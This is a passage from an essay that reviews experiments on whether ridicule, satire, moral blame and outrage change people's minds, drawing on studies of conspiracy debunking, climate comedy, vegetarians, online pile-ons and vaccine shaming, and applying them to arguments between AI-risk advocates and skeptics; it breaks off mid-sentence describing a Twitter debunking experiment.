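The gaps overstate the replies' effects. By chance, the people who heard the forecast initially believed the speech a little more than the others did, which accounts for nearly half of the gaps for the rational and ridiculing replies. The gap for ridicule also narrowly missed statistical significance, so a reader looking only at that gap might conclude that ridicule had failed. The fall of 0.11 SD is better evidence. It is reliable because people's answers were otherwise very stable, but it amounts to only about 3 points on a scale with a range of 80.

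Effects this small are common in the field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found mostly small or very small effects for the most common type of intervention, a short task that puts people in a more analytical or resistant frame of mind. Conversations with a chatbot that answered each person's own reasons reduced belief much more.

Ridicule didn't backfire in the experiment, and it lowered belief about as much as the rational reply did. But a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that its effect could have been anywhere from 2.4 points weaker to 1.3 points stronger. The rational reply lowered belief by only about 3.4 points, so ridicule could have been less than half as effective without the experiment detecting it.

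According to the paper's abstract, a reply worked better when listeners thought the speaker competent and intelligent, but the analysis doesn't support this. Listeners' ratings of the speaker correlated with how much they believed the conspiracy theory overall, but not with how much their belief changed. People who already think a theory is nonsense will tend to think well of someone who debunks it.

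Orosz and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so nobody knows whether the change lasted even a day. They also excluded 104 people who didn't finish both recordings. If many of them had quit because of the ridicule, the result would overstate its effectiveness. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the four groups ended up about the same size.

### From Hungarian bankers to AI skeptics

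Participants had heard the speech only minutes before the reply. Some of their beliefs were probably older, since the themes were familiar in Hungary and people who generally believe in conspiracies agreed with the speech more. But Orosz and colleagues didn't question anyone before the speech, so they can't separate old beliefs from new ones. The average score before the replies was 45, close to the middle of the scale, and nobody had defended the theory in public, so most of these listeners were more like the indifferent public than like Pinker. Orosz and colleagues report that strong and weak believers responded similarly, but they give no figures and don't make clear whether they mean the ridiculing reply or the rational one.

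Listeners heard the theory's logical flaws as well as ridicule of its believers, and either could have changed their minds. Alexander's letter to Pinker similarly contains both taunts and reasons. A post that only calls AI-risk skeptics idiots omits the arguments, which may have been what persuaded the listeners. Testing the jokes alone would require another group that heard them without the arguments.

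The weak result for empathy also doesn't show that kindness fails. The empathic reply asked people who believed the theory to sympathize with bankers and Jews, whom the theory had just accused of ruining their country, and it offered the believers themselves no sympathy. An equivalent in the AI debate would be to ask someone who thinks AI companies invented the danger as marketing to feel sorry for the companies.

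Orosz and colleagues meant the ridicule to make listeners distance themselves from conspiracy believers. Hardly anyone believes in Lizard Men, so a listener who is half convinced that bankers exploit Hungary can laugh at them and back away from the whole conspiracy theory. The paper cites a popular story about the Ku Klux Klan, in which the writer Stetson Kennedy exposed its secret handshakes and passwords in the 1940s and recruitment fell to zero within two weeks. Later writers have disputed Kennedy's account. Even if the story is true, it concerns people who were thinking of joining, not existing members. When someone ridicules the claim that AI fears are overblown, a reader who has just come across it can quietly drop it, but a skeptic who has written a book chapter on the subject can't.

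Former believers also think poorly of ridicule. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, concluded that mockery is ineffective at debunking conspiracy theories and may make believers defensive. This is weak evidence, because people may not know what changed their minds, and most would rather credit good arguments than embarrassment.

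In one way, the Hungarian experiment is closer to mockery of people who warn about AI than to mockery of skeptics, because its targets believed in a hidden threat that others dismiss. People can use the same technique whether or not they are right. Hellmann (2025), in *All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled*, analyzed climate articles on the Babylon Bee, a right-wing satire website, and found that they mostly attack politicians, activists and scientists instead of the evidence. Hellmann didn't measure how readers responded.

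### Climate comedy on television

In spring 2013, Brewer and McKnight showed each of 424 students one of three one-minute clips (*Climate as Comedy*, 2015). One clip was about Bigfoot. The other two came from satirical news programs, Jon Stewart's *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*, in which Stephen Colbert played a conservative host. These two clips contained jokes about a physicist who had doubted global warming, took money from oil billionaires to re-examine the data, and concluded that the warming was real.

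On a nine-point scale of certainty that global warming is happening, students averaged 6.32 after the Bigfoot clip, 6.91 after Stewart (0.30 SD higher) and 6.83 after Colbert (0.26 SD higher). The Stewart and Colbert clips also reported that research funded by oil billionaires had changed a skeptic's mind. Students might have found this striking news just as persuasive in an ordinary broadcast, which Brewer and McKnight didn't test.

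Conservatives did not gain reliably less than liberals. But only about a quarter of the students were conservative, which left about 30 in the Stewart and Bigfoot groups, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.7 SD. Colbert never dropped his act, and only 41% of conservatives realized that he believes in global warming, compared with 65% of liberals. A satirist who pretends to hold the target's view may lead some targets to think the satirist agrees with them.

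In a 2014 segment of *Last Week Tonight*, the comedian John Oliver mocked the one in four Americans who doubted global warming, comparing a poll on the subject to a poll on whether owls exist. He then staged a debate in which three skeptics faced 97 people who accepted the science, most of them in lab coats. When a skeptic tried to answer, Oliver shouted, "I can't hear you over the weight of scientific evidence!"

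Brewer and McKnight, in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, showed this segment to 138 people and an Oliver segment about internet regulation to 150. On seven-point scales, the climate segment raised people's own belief in human-caused warming by 0.33 points (0.24 SD) and their belief that most scientists accept it by 0.58 points (0.44 SD). The researchers also estimated the effect on people with the least and the most interest in the environment:

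| Belief | Least interested, other segment | Least interested, climate segment | Most interested, other segment | Most interested, climate segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are warming the planet | 4.04 | 4.87 | 6.64 | 6.75 |
| Most scientists think so | 4.48 | 5.87 | 6.32 | 6.43 |

Uninterested participants seem to have learned a good deal about what scientists think. They may also have changed their own beliefs more than interested participants did, although that difference could be due to chance. The most interested participants were already near the top of the scale, so their scores could not rise much.

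The evidence about doubters is much weaker. The segment's effect did not differ reliably by party, but the participants were mostly students and other young people who leaned away from the Republican Party. Brewer and McKnight also excluded 15 people who watched the climate segment and then gave the wrong answer about what Oliver thinks. Those 15 believed in global warming less than the other viewers did, and they may have stopped listening when Oliver started mocking doubters. The other group wasn't asked the question, so Brewer and McKnight couldn't exclude similar people from it. With the 15 included, the effect on people's own beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

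*The Role of Late-Night Infotainment Comedy in Communicating Climate Change Consensus* reports an experiment with the same Oliver segment and 159 older Americans (average age 51). The segment made liberals more willing to act on climate change. It may also have widened the gap between liberals and conservatives on policies for adapting to climate change, but not on policies for limiting it. Both results are uncertain because each group had only about 80 people, and even fewer liberals or conservatives.

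### Whether the jokes add anything

None of these experiments included a serious version of the same message, so they show that satirical messages can persuade people but not that the satire itself helped. As a rough comparison, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* simply told people how many climate scientists agree. Among 10,527 participants, this corrected misperceptions about scientists by 0.47 SD, about as much as Oliver did. It raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 SD, compared with 0.24 for Oliver, but Oliver's figure comes from so few people that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5.

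Oliver's segment may therefore have worked mainly because viewers learned that nearly all scientists agree. AI experts disagree about extinction risk far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. An accurate AI version of the sketch would show a more even split among experts and would probably persuade fewer people.

*Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019) compared mockery of one side with mockery of both. In the experiment, 141 students each watched one of three videos. In a video from the satirical news site The Onion, a fake scientist complained about how hard it is to organize a worldwide conspiracy to make people believe in global warming. A Weather Channel video made fun of both sides and showed one surfer accusing another of "melting all the glaciers." The control video was about a broken Ferris wheel.

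Students who watched The Onion's video about climate change thought harder about the message and argued with it more, while those who watched The Weather Channel's video, which mocked both sides, tended to dismiss it as just a joke. In an earlier paper with the same design, Anderson and Becker (2018) found that The Onion's video made people who hadn't considered climate change important surer that it is real and more worried about it. The Weather Channel's video had no such effect.

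The videos differed in more than whether they took a side, so taking sides may not explain the result. The Onion's was more critical and ironic, and it contained the argument that a conspiracy of every climate scientist in the world would be hard to organize. The result for arguing back is also ambiguous. Humor is supposed to distract people from thinking of objections, but the funny video produced more of them. However, the fake scientist claimed that global warming was a hoax, so viewers who looked for flaws in what he said were agreeing with the satirist.

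*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* describes experiments that separated satirical criticism from humor. In the climate change experiment, which had 486 participants, those who saw a satirical message averaged 82.1 on an attitude measure, and those who saw a merely humorous one averaged 83.4. The difference is less than 0.1 SD and could easily be chance, so this experiment gives no reason to think that criticizing someone makes a joke more persuasive.

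The largest body of evidence on humor in general is a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues. It pooled 89 studies and found that humor makes messages more persuasive, according to *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* describes an earlier review, which concluded that humor might attract attention but didn't change minds. Walter and colleagues found weaker effects for health than for other topics, possibly because people think longer about their health than about what to buy. They also found that moderately funny messages work better than very funny ones, according to *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

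Much of the research on humor and persuasion concerns advertising, and advertisers rarely mock their customers, so these results don't transfer easily to ridicule. If AI risk, like health, is a serious subject that people think over, advocates should also expect less from humor than advertisers would.

### Watching someone else get laughed at

Onlookers may respond to the mockery itself, whatever the argument. The psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson called this "jeer pressure" in the title of a 2000 article on how people behave after they observe ridicule of others. Their paper *Is It You or Is It Me?* describes three studies in which people listened to someone mock another person, mock himself or herself, or joke without ridiculing anyone. In two of the studies, those who heard another person mocked conformed more to what they thought others believed than those who heard self-mockery.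 They also behaved as if they were more afraid of failing. *Humor as an abrasive or a lubricant in social situations* (Janes, 2015), a later discussion of this research, describes jeer pressure as an inhibiting effect that makes people afraid of standing out.

These studies are the best support for the conformity theory, but they should worry advocates as much as encourage them. People conformed to what they thought others believed, and those others may disagree with the person doing the mocking. If an advocate ridicules Pinker in front of an audience that mostly agrees with him, the pressure to conform may push undecided onlookers toward skepticism. If most of the audience fears AI, the same joke may silence someone with a useful objection. The studies also measured conformity soon after people heard the ridicule, so it is unclear whether anyone's private beliefs changed permanently. Advocates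 who want to be funny without creating this pressure could try mocking themselves.

### *Don't Look Up* and who chooses to watch

In the film *Don't Look Up*, released in December 2021, scientists discover a comet heading for Earth and can't get anyone to take it seriously. Director Adam McKay intended it as satire about climate change, and some of the deniers wear red baseball hats like those of Donald Trump's supporters. By January 9, 2022, people had streamed it on Netflix for 322 million hours, enough for up to 140 million viewings, according to Svoboda's *The phenomenon of ‘Don’t Look Up’ (Part 2)*.

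At a Harvard panel on the film *Don't Look Up*, Pinker argued that comedy is counterproductive when it belittles its target, especially if solving the problem requires the target's help (*Mixed reviews for Don't Look Up at Harvard event*, Harvard Gazette, 2022). He objected to elites "looking down on all the morons who simply don't acknowledge there's a problem".

One survey seems to prove him right. Marshall and Lu report in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* that Republicans who watched the film became 15% less supportive of immediate government action on climate change, while Independents became 9% more supportive and Democrats 1% more. The survey had more than 2,700 responses. Marshall and Lu work for Potential Energy, which campaigns on climate change. If the drop among Republicans is real, the film backfired by reducing policy support in the group it mocks.

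Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 Americans in spring 2022 for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* and drew a more hopeful conclusion. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had felt deeply absorbed in the film cared more about climate change. The two surveys could both be accurate, since a minority of Republican viewers may have loved the film while most of the others hated it. But in both surveys, people had chosen for themselves whether to watch. Republicans who already cared about the climate would have found it easier to get absorbed, and Republicans who strongly opposed climate policy may have watched to complain about it.

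A randomized trial could settle whether satire persuades doubters or entrenches them. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* describes a trial with 1,014 participants that used a climate-themed episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. The episode increased belief in climate change and support for action, and the gains shrank but often remained a week or more later. Researchers could run the same trial with the satirical film *Don't Look Up* and report the results for doubters separately.

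Even that trial would leave out people's choice of what to watch. A commentary in The Conversation on the film assumed that it would draw people who were already concerned, and that those it mocks would be less inclined to watch. Television satire attracts a similar audience. In a 2015 telephone survey that Brewer and McKnight mention, viewers of *Last Week Tonight* were disproportionately young, educated and either Democrats or independents. Experimenters override these preferences, as in the experiment with The Onion's video, where participants couldn't move on for two minutes.

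Selective viewing limits the harm satire does as well as the good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satirical video about AI raises the risk estimates of people with no firm view by 2 points, lowers those of AI-risk skeptics by 5 points, and doesn't affect people who are already worried. If researchers show it to 10,000 people chosen at random, of whom 5,000 have no firm view and 3,000 are skeptics, the average estimate falls by half a point. If 10,000 people choose to watch it online, of whom 3,500 have no firm view and only 500 are skeptics, the average rises by almost half a point. The online result could change if skeptics' friends shared clips of the video as an example of how the other side talks about skeptics.

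Satire suits the indifferent public better than it suits skeptics. People who don't follow the news will watch a comedian for fun, and the uninterested seem to have gained the most from John Oliver and The Onion. But Little points out in *The use of satire to communicate science in Don't Look Up* that the people being mocked are also people the message needs to reach.

Ordinary articles can shift climate skeptics' views, at least when researchers pay them to read. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which skeptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Among the 935 skeptics in the analysis, the climate articles made climate change seem more urgent by 0.23 SD. A broader measure that included policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07 SD. These gains are small,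 but none of the satire experiments has shown a reliable gain among people who already doubted the message.

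## Experiments on moral condemnation and identity threat

Satire makes doubters look foolish. Advocates such as Miller want the public to judge certain people more harshly, as wrongdoers. Psychologists have studied this kind of blame among people who eat meat, post offensive jokes or refuse vaccines. They have usually measured what people think of whoever does the blaming, and less often whether anyone changes their mind.

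### Expecting to be judged

Many meat-eaters assume that vegetarians look down on them. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students to rate people's morality from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral). The students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points above other people, but they expected vegetarians to put the gap at 2.89 points. They also wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians, and almost half the students gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior students expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (r = −0.52).

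In a second study, Minson and Monin had half of 255 meat-eating students estimate how moral they would seem to vegetarians before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half rated vegetarians first. Thinking about vegetarians' judgment beforehand lowered the ratings by about 0.3 SD, although no vegetarian had criticized the students. Actual criticism might have a larger effect.

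The students' attitudes to meat did not harden. Those who had thought about being judged before they rated vegetarians supported meat-eating slightly less than the others, by about 0.2 SD, which could be chance. Minson and Monin suggest that people who have already "shot the messenger" feel less need to attack the message. To check, they questioned 37 more students without asking them to think about being judged, and found that support for meat-eating was close to that of the group who had disparaged vegetarians. But the average for 37 people could easily be off by 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and the two original groups were only 0.23 points apart, so this check is too imprecise to confirm or rule out their explanation.

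The students also expected more blame than they would have received. In a survey by Minson and Monin, vegetarians rated meat-eaters' morality at −0.33 on average, while meat-eaters expected a rating of −1.14. If AI researchers overestimate how much people who fear AI despise them, an advocate might gain something by telling them he doesn't despise them, though nobody has tested this.

People who have something to feel guilty about react differently to someone who takes a moral stand than people who don't. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which some participants had to pick a burglar from a lineup where the evidence pointed to the only Black man, while others only watched. Participants then learned about someone who had refused to choose and had called the task offensive. Those who had only watched liked this rebel better than someone who had gone along with the task, but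 those who had accused the Black man themselves disliked the rebel.

This supports the distinction between targets and onlookers. Members of the public might admire an engineer who quits an AI company on principle, while colleagues who stayed resent them. These results all concern feelings toward the person who takes a moral stand, so they fit source derogation better than entrenchment.

### When many people join in

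Onlookers may approve of a single rebuke but object when there are ten. Sawaoka and Monin tested this in 2018 in six experiments with 3,377 participants, as de Witte (2018) reported for Stanford. The experiments used offensive posts based on real scandals. One showed a charity worker making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery, a US military burial ground. Some participants saw two angry replies to a post, and others saw ten.

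*Bad Mobs of Good People*, by Neuroskeptic, reports that participants thought worse of a critic who was one of ten than of a lone critic, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale (0.3 to 0.4 SD). Even the first person to reply lost approval when others followed, despite having no control over them. The extra disapproval seemed to come from sympathy for the offender, and critics also lost approval when the offender was a white supremacist. Participants who had written their own rebuke of the offender didn't feel this sympathy, so people who join a pile-on are poor judges of how it looks to others.

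Sawaoka and Monin then studied whether a pile-on persuades onlookers that the offender deserves blame. *The paradox of viral outrage* (Reynolds, 2019) describes seven further studies in which 3,406 people again saw either two or ten angry replies. Those who saw ten felt more outraged, but also more sympathetic to the offender. Overall, they were no more likely to condemn the offender or want to punish them. *Viral outrage* (Sawaoka, 2019) explains that outrage raised condemnation while sympathy lowered it, so the two effects offset each other.

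This result gives some support to the conformity theory. Seeing ten replies made people think that condemnation was normal and made them angrier themselves, but this didn't help the critics because sympathy cancelled it out. Since every participant saw at least two rebukes, the studies can't show whether the first one or two persuaded anybody.

Nearly all the posts in these experiments were jokes that most people would find tasteless. Most people don't find it offensive to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, so onlookers might start to sympathize with an AI-risk skeptic sooner. A skeptic as prominent as Pinker also has defenders, and the experiments included none. Neuroskeptic predicts that adding defenders would make onlookers more tolerant of the critics, presumably because the fight would look less one-sided.

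In one of the seven studies, participants believed that other people were more outraged and less sympathetic than they were themselves. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found a similar mistake on social media, where readers thought that people who wrote messages were more outraged than those people reported being. This led readers to overestimate how hostile and extreme whole groups were. On Kahan's theory, that overestimate is harmful because people who think the other side despises them have more reason to stay loyal to their own. A few angry posts about AI-risk skeptics could lead skeptics to overestimate how angry people worried about AI are as a group.

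### Moral arguments against a technology

A writer can argue that a technology is wrong without blaming the people who support it. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested such arguments about software for predicting and monitoring crime and algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire. Some American participants read moral arguments that the technology was harmful, biased or a threat to liberty, others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description. In the first two experiments, participants had also given their views a week earlier.

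Afterwards everyone rated how much they supported the technology, and how far their position rested on their beliefs about right and wrong. The table shows the differences from the control group:

| Technology | Argument | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 SD | +0.24 SD |
| | Liberty | −0.42 SD | +0.16 SD |
| | Practical | −0.43 SD | −0.10 SD, could be chance |
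| Hiring algorithms (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 SD | +0.22 SD |
| | Practical | −0.46 SD | −0.15 SD |
| Hiring algorithms, second experiment (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 SD | +0.55 SD |
| | Practical | −0.67 SD | −0.20 SD |

Moral arguments persuaded people about as well as practical ones and did not backfire, but they also made people treat the subject as a matter of conscience. In the last experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested whether this made people less willing to compromise. They told each participant to negotiate with someone who held the opposite view. Both chose among six policies, from using the algorithm fully to not using it at all, and earned money only if they chose the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their opponent 0.16 SD less than the control group did. They were also more willing to vote for a politician who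 agreed with them and refused to compromise.

The evidence that practical arguments are better for compromise is weaker. People who read a practical argument offered their opponent about as much as the control group did. Their offers differed from those of people who read the moral argument by only 0.10 SD, which could be due to chance. Other measures gave mixed results.

Even a slightly lower willingness to compromise may matter to a campaigner who wants AI regulated. Robbins pointed out that Pinker and Alexander both want regulation. A law that both could support would probably require each to accept something he dislikes. A campaigner recruiting committed activists may prefer readers with strong moral convictions, since such people are more politically active.

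Moral arguments may also work better on some audiences than others. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which moral appeals were more persuasive than nonmoral ones among people whose existing view rested on morality, and less persuasive among people whose view didn't. People who rarely think about AI are more likely to be in the second group, so practical arguments may work better on them. The results on hiring algorithms suggest the difference is small, since participants had probably thought little about the subject and both kinds of argument worked.

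None of these messages blamed the reader. They tested something like "this work is wrong", not "you are evil".

### Whether outrage helps a cause

Spring, Cameron and Cikara argued in 2018 that psychologists have been too hard on outrage. They said that studies of public blame look mostly at its immediate effects, while research on conflict between groups shows that anger can lead people to act together over a long period. Penn State's *Does putting the brakes on outrage bottle up social change?* describes one of their examples. Women who became angry after reading that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs were more likely to say they would campaign for equal pay, and more likely to take political action later. Cameron accepted that pile-ons make the blamers look worse, but thought they could still do good over time.

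In Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?*, Spring adds that people often treat an accuser's anger as worse than whatever caused it, which lets the accused avoid the accusation. The same could happen to people who warn about AI if listeners discuss their tone instead of their argument. But Spring says researchers don't yet know when outrage leads to activism and when it leads to aggression.

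Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, replied that outrage can motivate people but makes them act less wisely. Angry people think less about long-term consequences, distrust others more and oversimplify. Social media also makes outrage so easy to express that people can no longer use it to judge which causes deserve attention. They give an example from 2018, when people were angry at President Trump for calling a woman "Horseface" while the government was still keeping 245 migrant children from their parents. They also cite a survey in which 27% of American adults said they had held back from posting something after seeing others harassed online. A pile-on can therefore silence onlookers as well as its targets, as the conformity theory predicts.

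The two sides are partly discussing different audiences. Spring and her co-authors are mainly concerned with motivating people who already have a grievance, and their evidence has little bearing on how to change an opponent's mind. But even among sympathizers, outrage may do more to spread a message than to prompt action. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, analyzed 1.29 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions, using software to rate how much outrage each post expressed. For each additional standard deviation of outrage, posts received roughly 7% more likes and 10% more reposts, but petitions shared in more outraged posts received no more signatures.

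Other language did better at getting signatures, which rose by about 12% for each standard deviation increase in language about taking action, 10% for words such as "we" and "us", and 16% for words about kindness and helping. Posts with such language got few or no extra likes or reposts, so an advocate who judges posts by how widely they spread could learn to write posts that fewer people act on.

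Leach and colleagues only observed what people posted, so they can't conclude that outrage failed to produce signatures. Petitions about shocking events may attract angry posts whatever the campaigner writes. Outrage may also have helped indirectly by making posts spread further, since petitions whose posts spread further got more signatures. Among petitions whose posts spread equally far, those with more outrage had fewer signatures.

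### The same criticism from outsiders

How threatening people find criticism of their group depends partly on who makes it. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reported three experiments in which people took such criticism worse from outsiders than from fellow members, a pattern psychologists now call the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey said in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004) that Australians were just as defensive toward a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for years as toward one who had never been there. The critic's motive seems to be what matters. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) reported three more experiments on the reasons for the effect, and later researchers cite it for the finding that people see insiders' criticism as more constructive.

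Thürmer and McCrea (2021) write in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early experiments were too small. They found the effect again in a larger, preregistered experiment (one with its design and analysis fixed in advance). To their surprise, it was even larger among bystanders who belonged to neither group.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, repeated the test with 2,207 people in China, Canada and Japan. Participants read comments describing a country's people as difficult to work with, attributed either to someone from that country or to a foreigner. They then decided how many lottery tickets, from 0 to 12, to give the commenter. Participants received five tickets plus half as many as they gave, so giving none instead of 12 meant losing six tickets themselves.

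In all three countries, people rejected criticism of their own nation more when it came from a foreigner, and the effect was largest in China. They also paid to punish critics. In Canada and Japan, but not in China, people reacted the same way on behalf of other nations, which group loyalty can't explain. They may think it is rude to criticize a group from outside. Three experiments in *Rules of engagement* also suggest this. Participants preferred internal critics both for their own group and for others, partly because they thought insiders knew more and meant better.

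The comments about nations were attacks on character with no argument attached. *Intergroup Sensitivity and Promoting Sustainable Consumption* (2022) comes closer to the AI dispute because the critic wanted people to change what they do. In this experiment, 260 meat-eaters read that "our world is literally on fire" and that meat-eaters care more about their comfort than about stopping it. Some thought a vegan had written the comment. Others thought a fellow meat-eater had, and saw "we" in place of "they". These are the averages on seven-point scales:

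| | From a meat-eater | From a vegan |
|---|---|---|
| How constructive the comment seemed | 5.36 | 4.58 |
| How threatening it seemed | 3.20 | 4.63 |
| Opinion of the writer | 3.86 | 2.93 |

The drop in opinion of the writer is about 0.8 SD, as large as the damage from insults in Yuan's experiments. It could be due to the writer's being vegan or to the wording, because the meat-eater shared the blame by writing "we", while the vegan blamed only other people. An AI researcher who says "we are being reckless" has the advantages of both belonging to the criticized group and sharing the blame, unlike a campaigner who says "they are being reckless".

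Readers of the meat-eater's comment were also somewhat more willing to support a campaign to eat vegan food for a month, but the difference was reliable only when two questions were combined. Thürmer, Bamberg and colleagues (2024) then ran two preregistered experiments in which meat-eaters chose a meal after reading similar criticism. They again rejected the message more when it came from a vegan, but their meal choices did not detectably differ. As with insults, the critic's reputation clearly suffered, but there is little evidence of other harm.

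In three experiments by Adelman and Dasgupta (2018, *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*), insiders lost their advantage when people felt that their group was under threat. If AI researchers feel threatened by people calling them evil, they may stop listening to colleagues who share those critics' worries about safety and who had the best chance of persuading them. Criticism from insiders can also hurt more. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* mentions earlier research in which people reacted more emotionally to a poor evaluation from their own group as a whole than to one from another group.

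### Group loyalty and arithmetic

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked whether group loyalty changes what people conclude from evidence. They showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results from a test of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

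Patients who didn't use the cream did better, with 107 out of 128 (84%) improving, compared with 223 out of 298 (75%) of those who used it. Many people conclude that the cream works because they see that 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime went down or up, depending on whether the cities had banned carrying concealed handguns.

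People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most skilled. Stagnaro and colleagues could not reproduce this result, though they too found that politics biased people's answers.

Both experiments measured what participants believed a table showed. Nobody mocked or blamed them, so the results show how strong group loyalty can be even when people aren't treated with contempt.

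### Affirming people first

If people reject facts to protect their self-worth, raising their self-worth first should make them more willing to accept those facts. In a self-affirmation exercise, participants typically write about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or creativity, and a time when they lived up to it. In theory, this reminds them that they are decent people, which makes it easier to admit a mistake.

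Self-affirmation can soften feelings toward a critic. In the experiment with the burglary lineup, people who had accused the Black suspect disliked the rebel less if they had a chance to affirm themselves. Some research on criticism from outsiders similarly found that people were less likely to reject the criticism if they could affirm their group.

Self-affirmation has done less to change beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler (2019), in *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions*, ran three experiments on politically awkward facts, such as the rise in global temperatures. Graphs of the correct figures reduced false beliefs. Self-affirmation sometimes helped a little when people saw no new information, but it did not consistently make them more willing to accept the facts they were shown. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven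 Political Behavior*, combined studies by several research teams that had used different self-affirmation exercises. The exercises had little effect on factual beliefs, policy attitudes or feelings about the other party.

One explanation is that a few minutes of writing is too weak to change how secure people feel. Another is that threatened self-worth was never the main obstacle, which would fit the success of the graphs. Either way, opening with a compliment probably won't make an advocate's argument more convincing to a skeptic, though it might make the advocate more likable, as Yuan's polite blog posts did.

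### Shaming the unvaccinated

Moral blame is more likely to persuade people about vaccination than about most subjects, because someone who refuses a vaccine can infect others. In *Persuasive messaging to increase COVID-19 vaccine uptake intentions*, James, Bokemper and colleagues (2021) tested many messages on Americans in two survey experiments before the vaccines were widely available. Some messages described vaccination as a way to protect others and asked readers to imagine how embarrassed or guilty they would feel if they refused it and infected someone. Messages like these made people more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated, more willing to persuade others to do so, and harsher in their judgment of those who refused.

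This is evidence that an appeal to shame can work. However, the study measured intentions to get vaccinated, not vaccinations, and few participants could have already refused the vaccine because most people couldn't get it yet. The message warned them about an embarrassment they could still avoid, whereas someone who has already refused can escape the shame only by admitting fault.

By the following winter, many unvaccinated people had come to see refusal as part of who they were. *The association between vaccination status identification and societal polarization* (Henkel, Sprengholz and colleagues, 2023) followed about 2,000 unvaccinated and more than 3,000 vaccinated people in Germany and Austria. Unvaccinated people who identified more strongly with their status felt more reactance to compulsory vaccination. The study can't show that public blame created this identity, because people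 who were already angrier may have adopted it more readily.

Doubting AI risk is also harder to condemn than refusing a vaccine. A skeptic who keeps the opinion private endangers nobody, and the causal chain from stating it publicly to a catastrophe is long and disputed. James and colleagues' messages would have been weaker if readers had doubted that COVID-19 was dangerous, as skeptics doubt that AI is.

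### Harsh advocates and their moderate allies

Harsh advocates could make people think worse of their whole movement, or they could make its moderates look reasonable by comparison. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this question, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether another group in the same movement was radical in its aims or its tactics.

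The radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderates. The description of the moderates stayed the same, but participants saw them as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Radical aims didn't have this effect. The experiments measured support for an organization, so they don't show that anyone became more worried about animals or the climate.

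However, in an earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which extreme protests, such as blocking highways, reduced support for the movement that used them. In five of the six, support for the cause itself also fell. A movement's moderates can therefore gain support even as its cause becomes less popular.

Miller's speeches might make someone like Soares, who asks for plain speaking without contempt, sound moderate. But calling developers evil is much milder than destroying property and may be too mild to produce a contrast. The contrast also requires onlookers to see two groups. Participants read descriptions that kept the factions apart, but someone who knows AI-safety advocates only from a few angry posts may assume they all talk that way.

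## Field experiments on hostile and respectful approaches

Most participants in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part, and many were paid to read or listen to the end, which AI-risk skeptics on social media are not. In a field experiment, researchers approach people in their daily lives, for instance by replying to a tweet or knocking on a door, and record what those people do over the following days or months.

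The researchers below tested polite corrections, moral rebukes, appeals to empathy and a few jokes. None of them insulted randomly chosen people, which would be hard to justify without their consent. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the effects of contempt, but they show how people react when a stranger criticizes them in public.

### Correcting someone in public

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories, such as a claim that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers replied from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, saying they were "uncertain about this article" and linking to a fact-check. The wording was about as gentle as the hedged reply Martel and colleagues tested in their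 survey.

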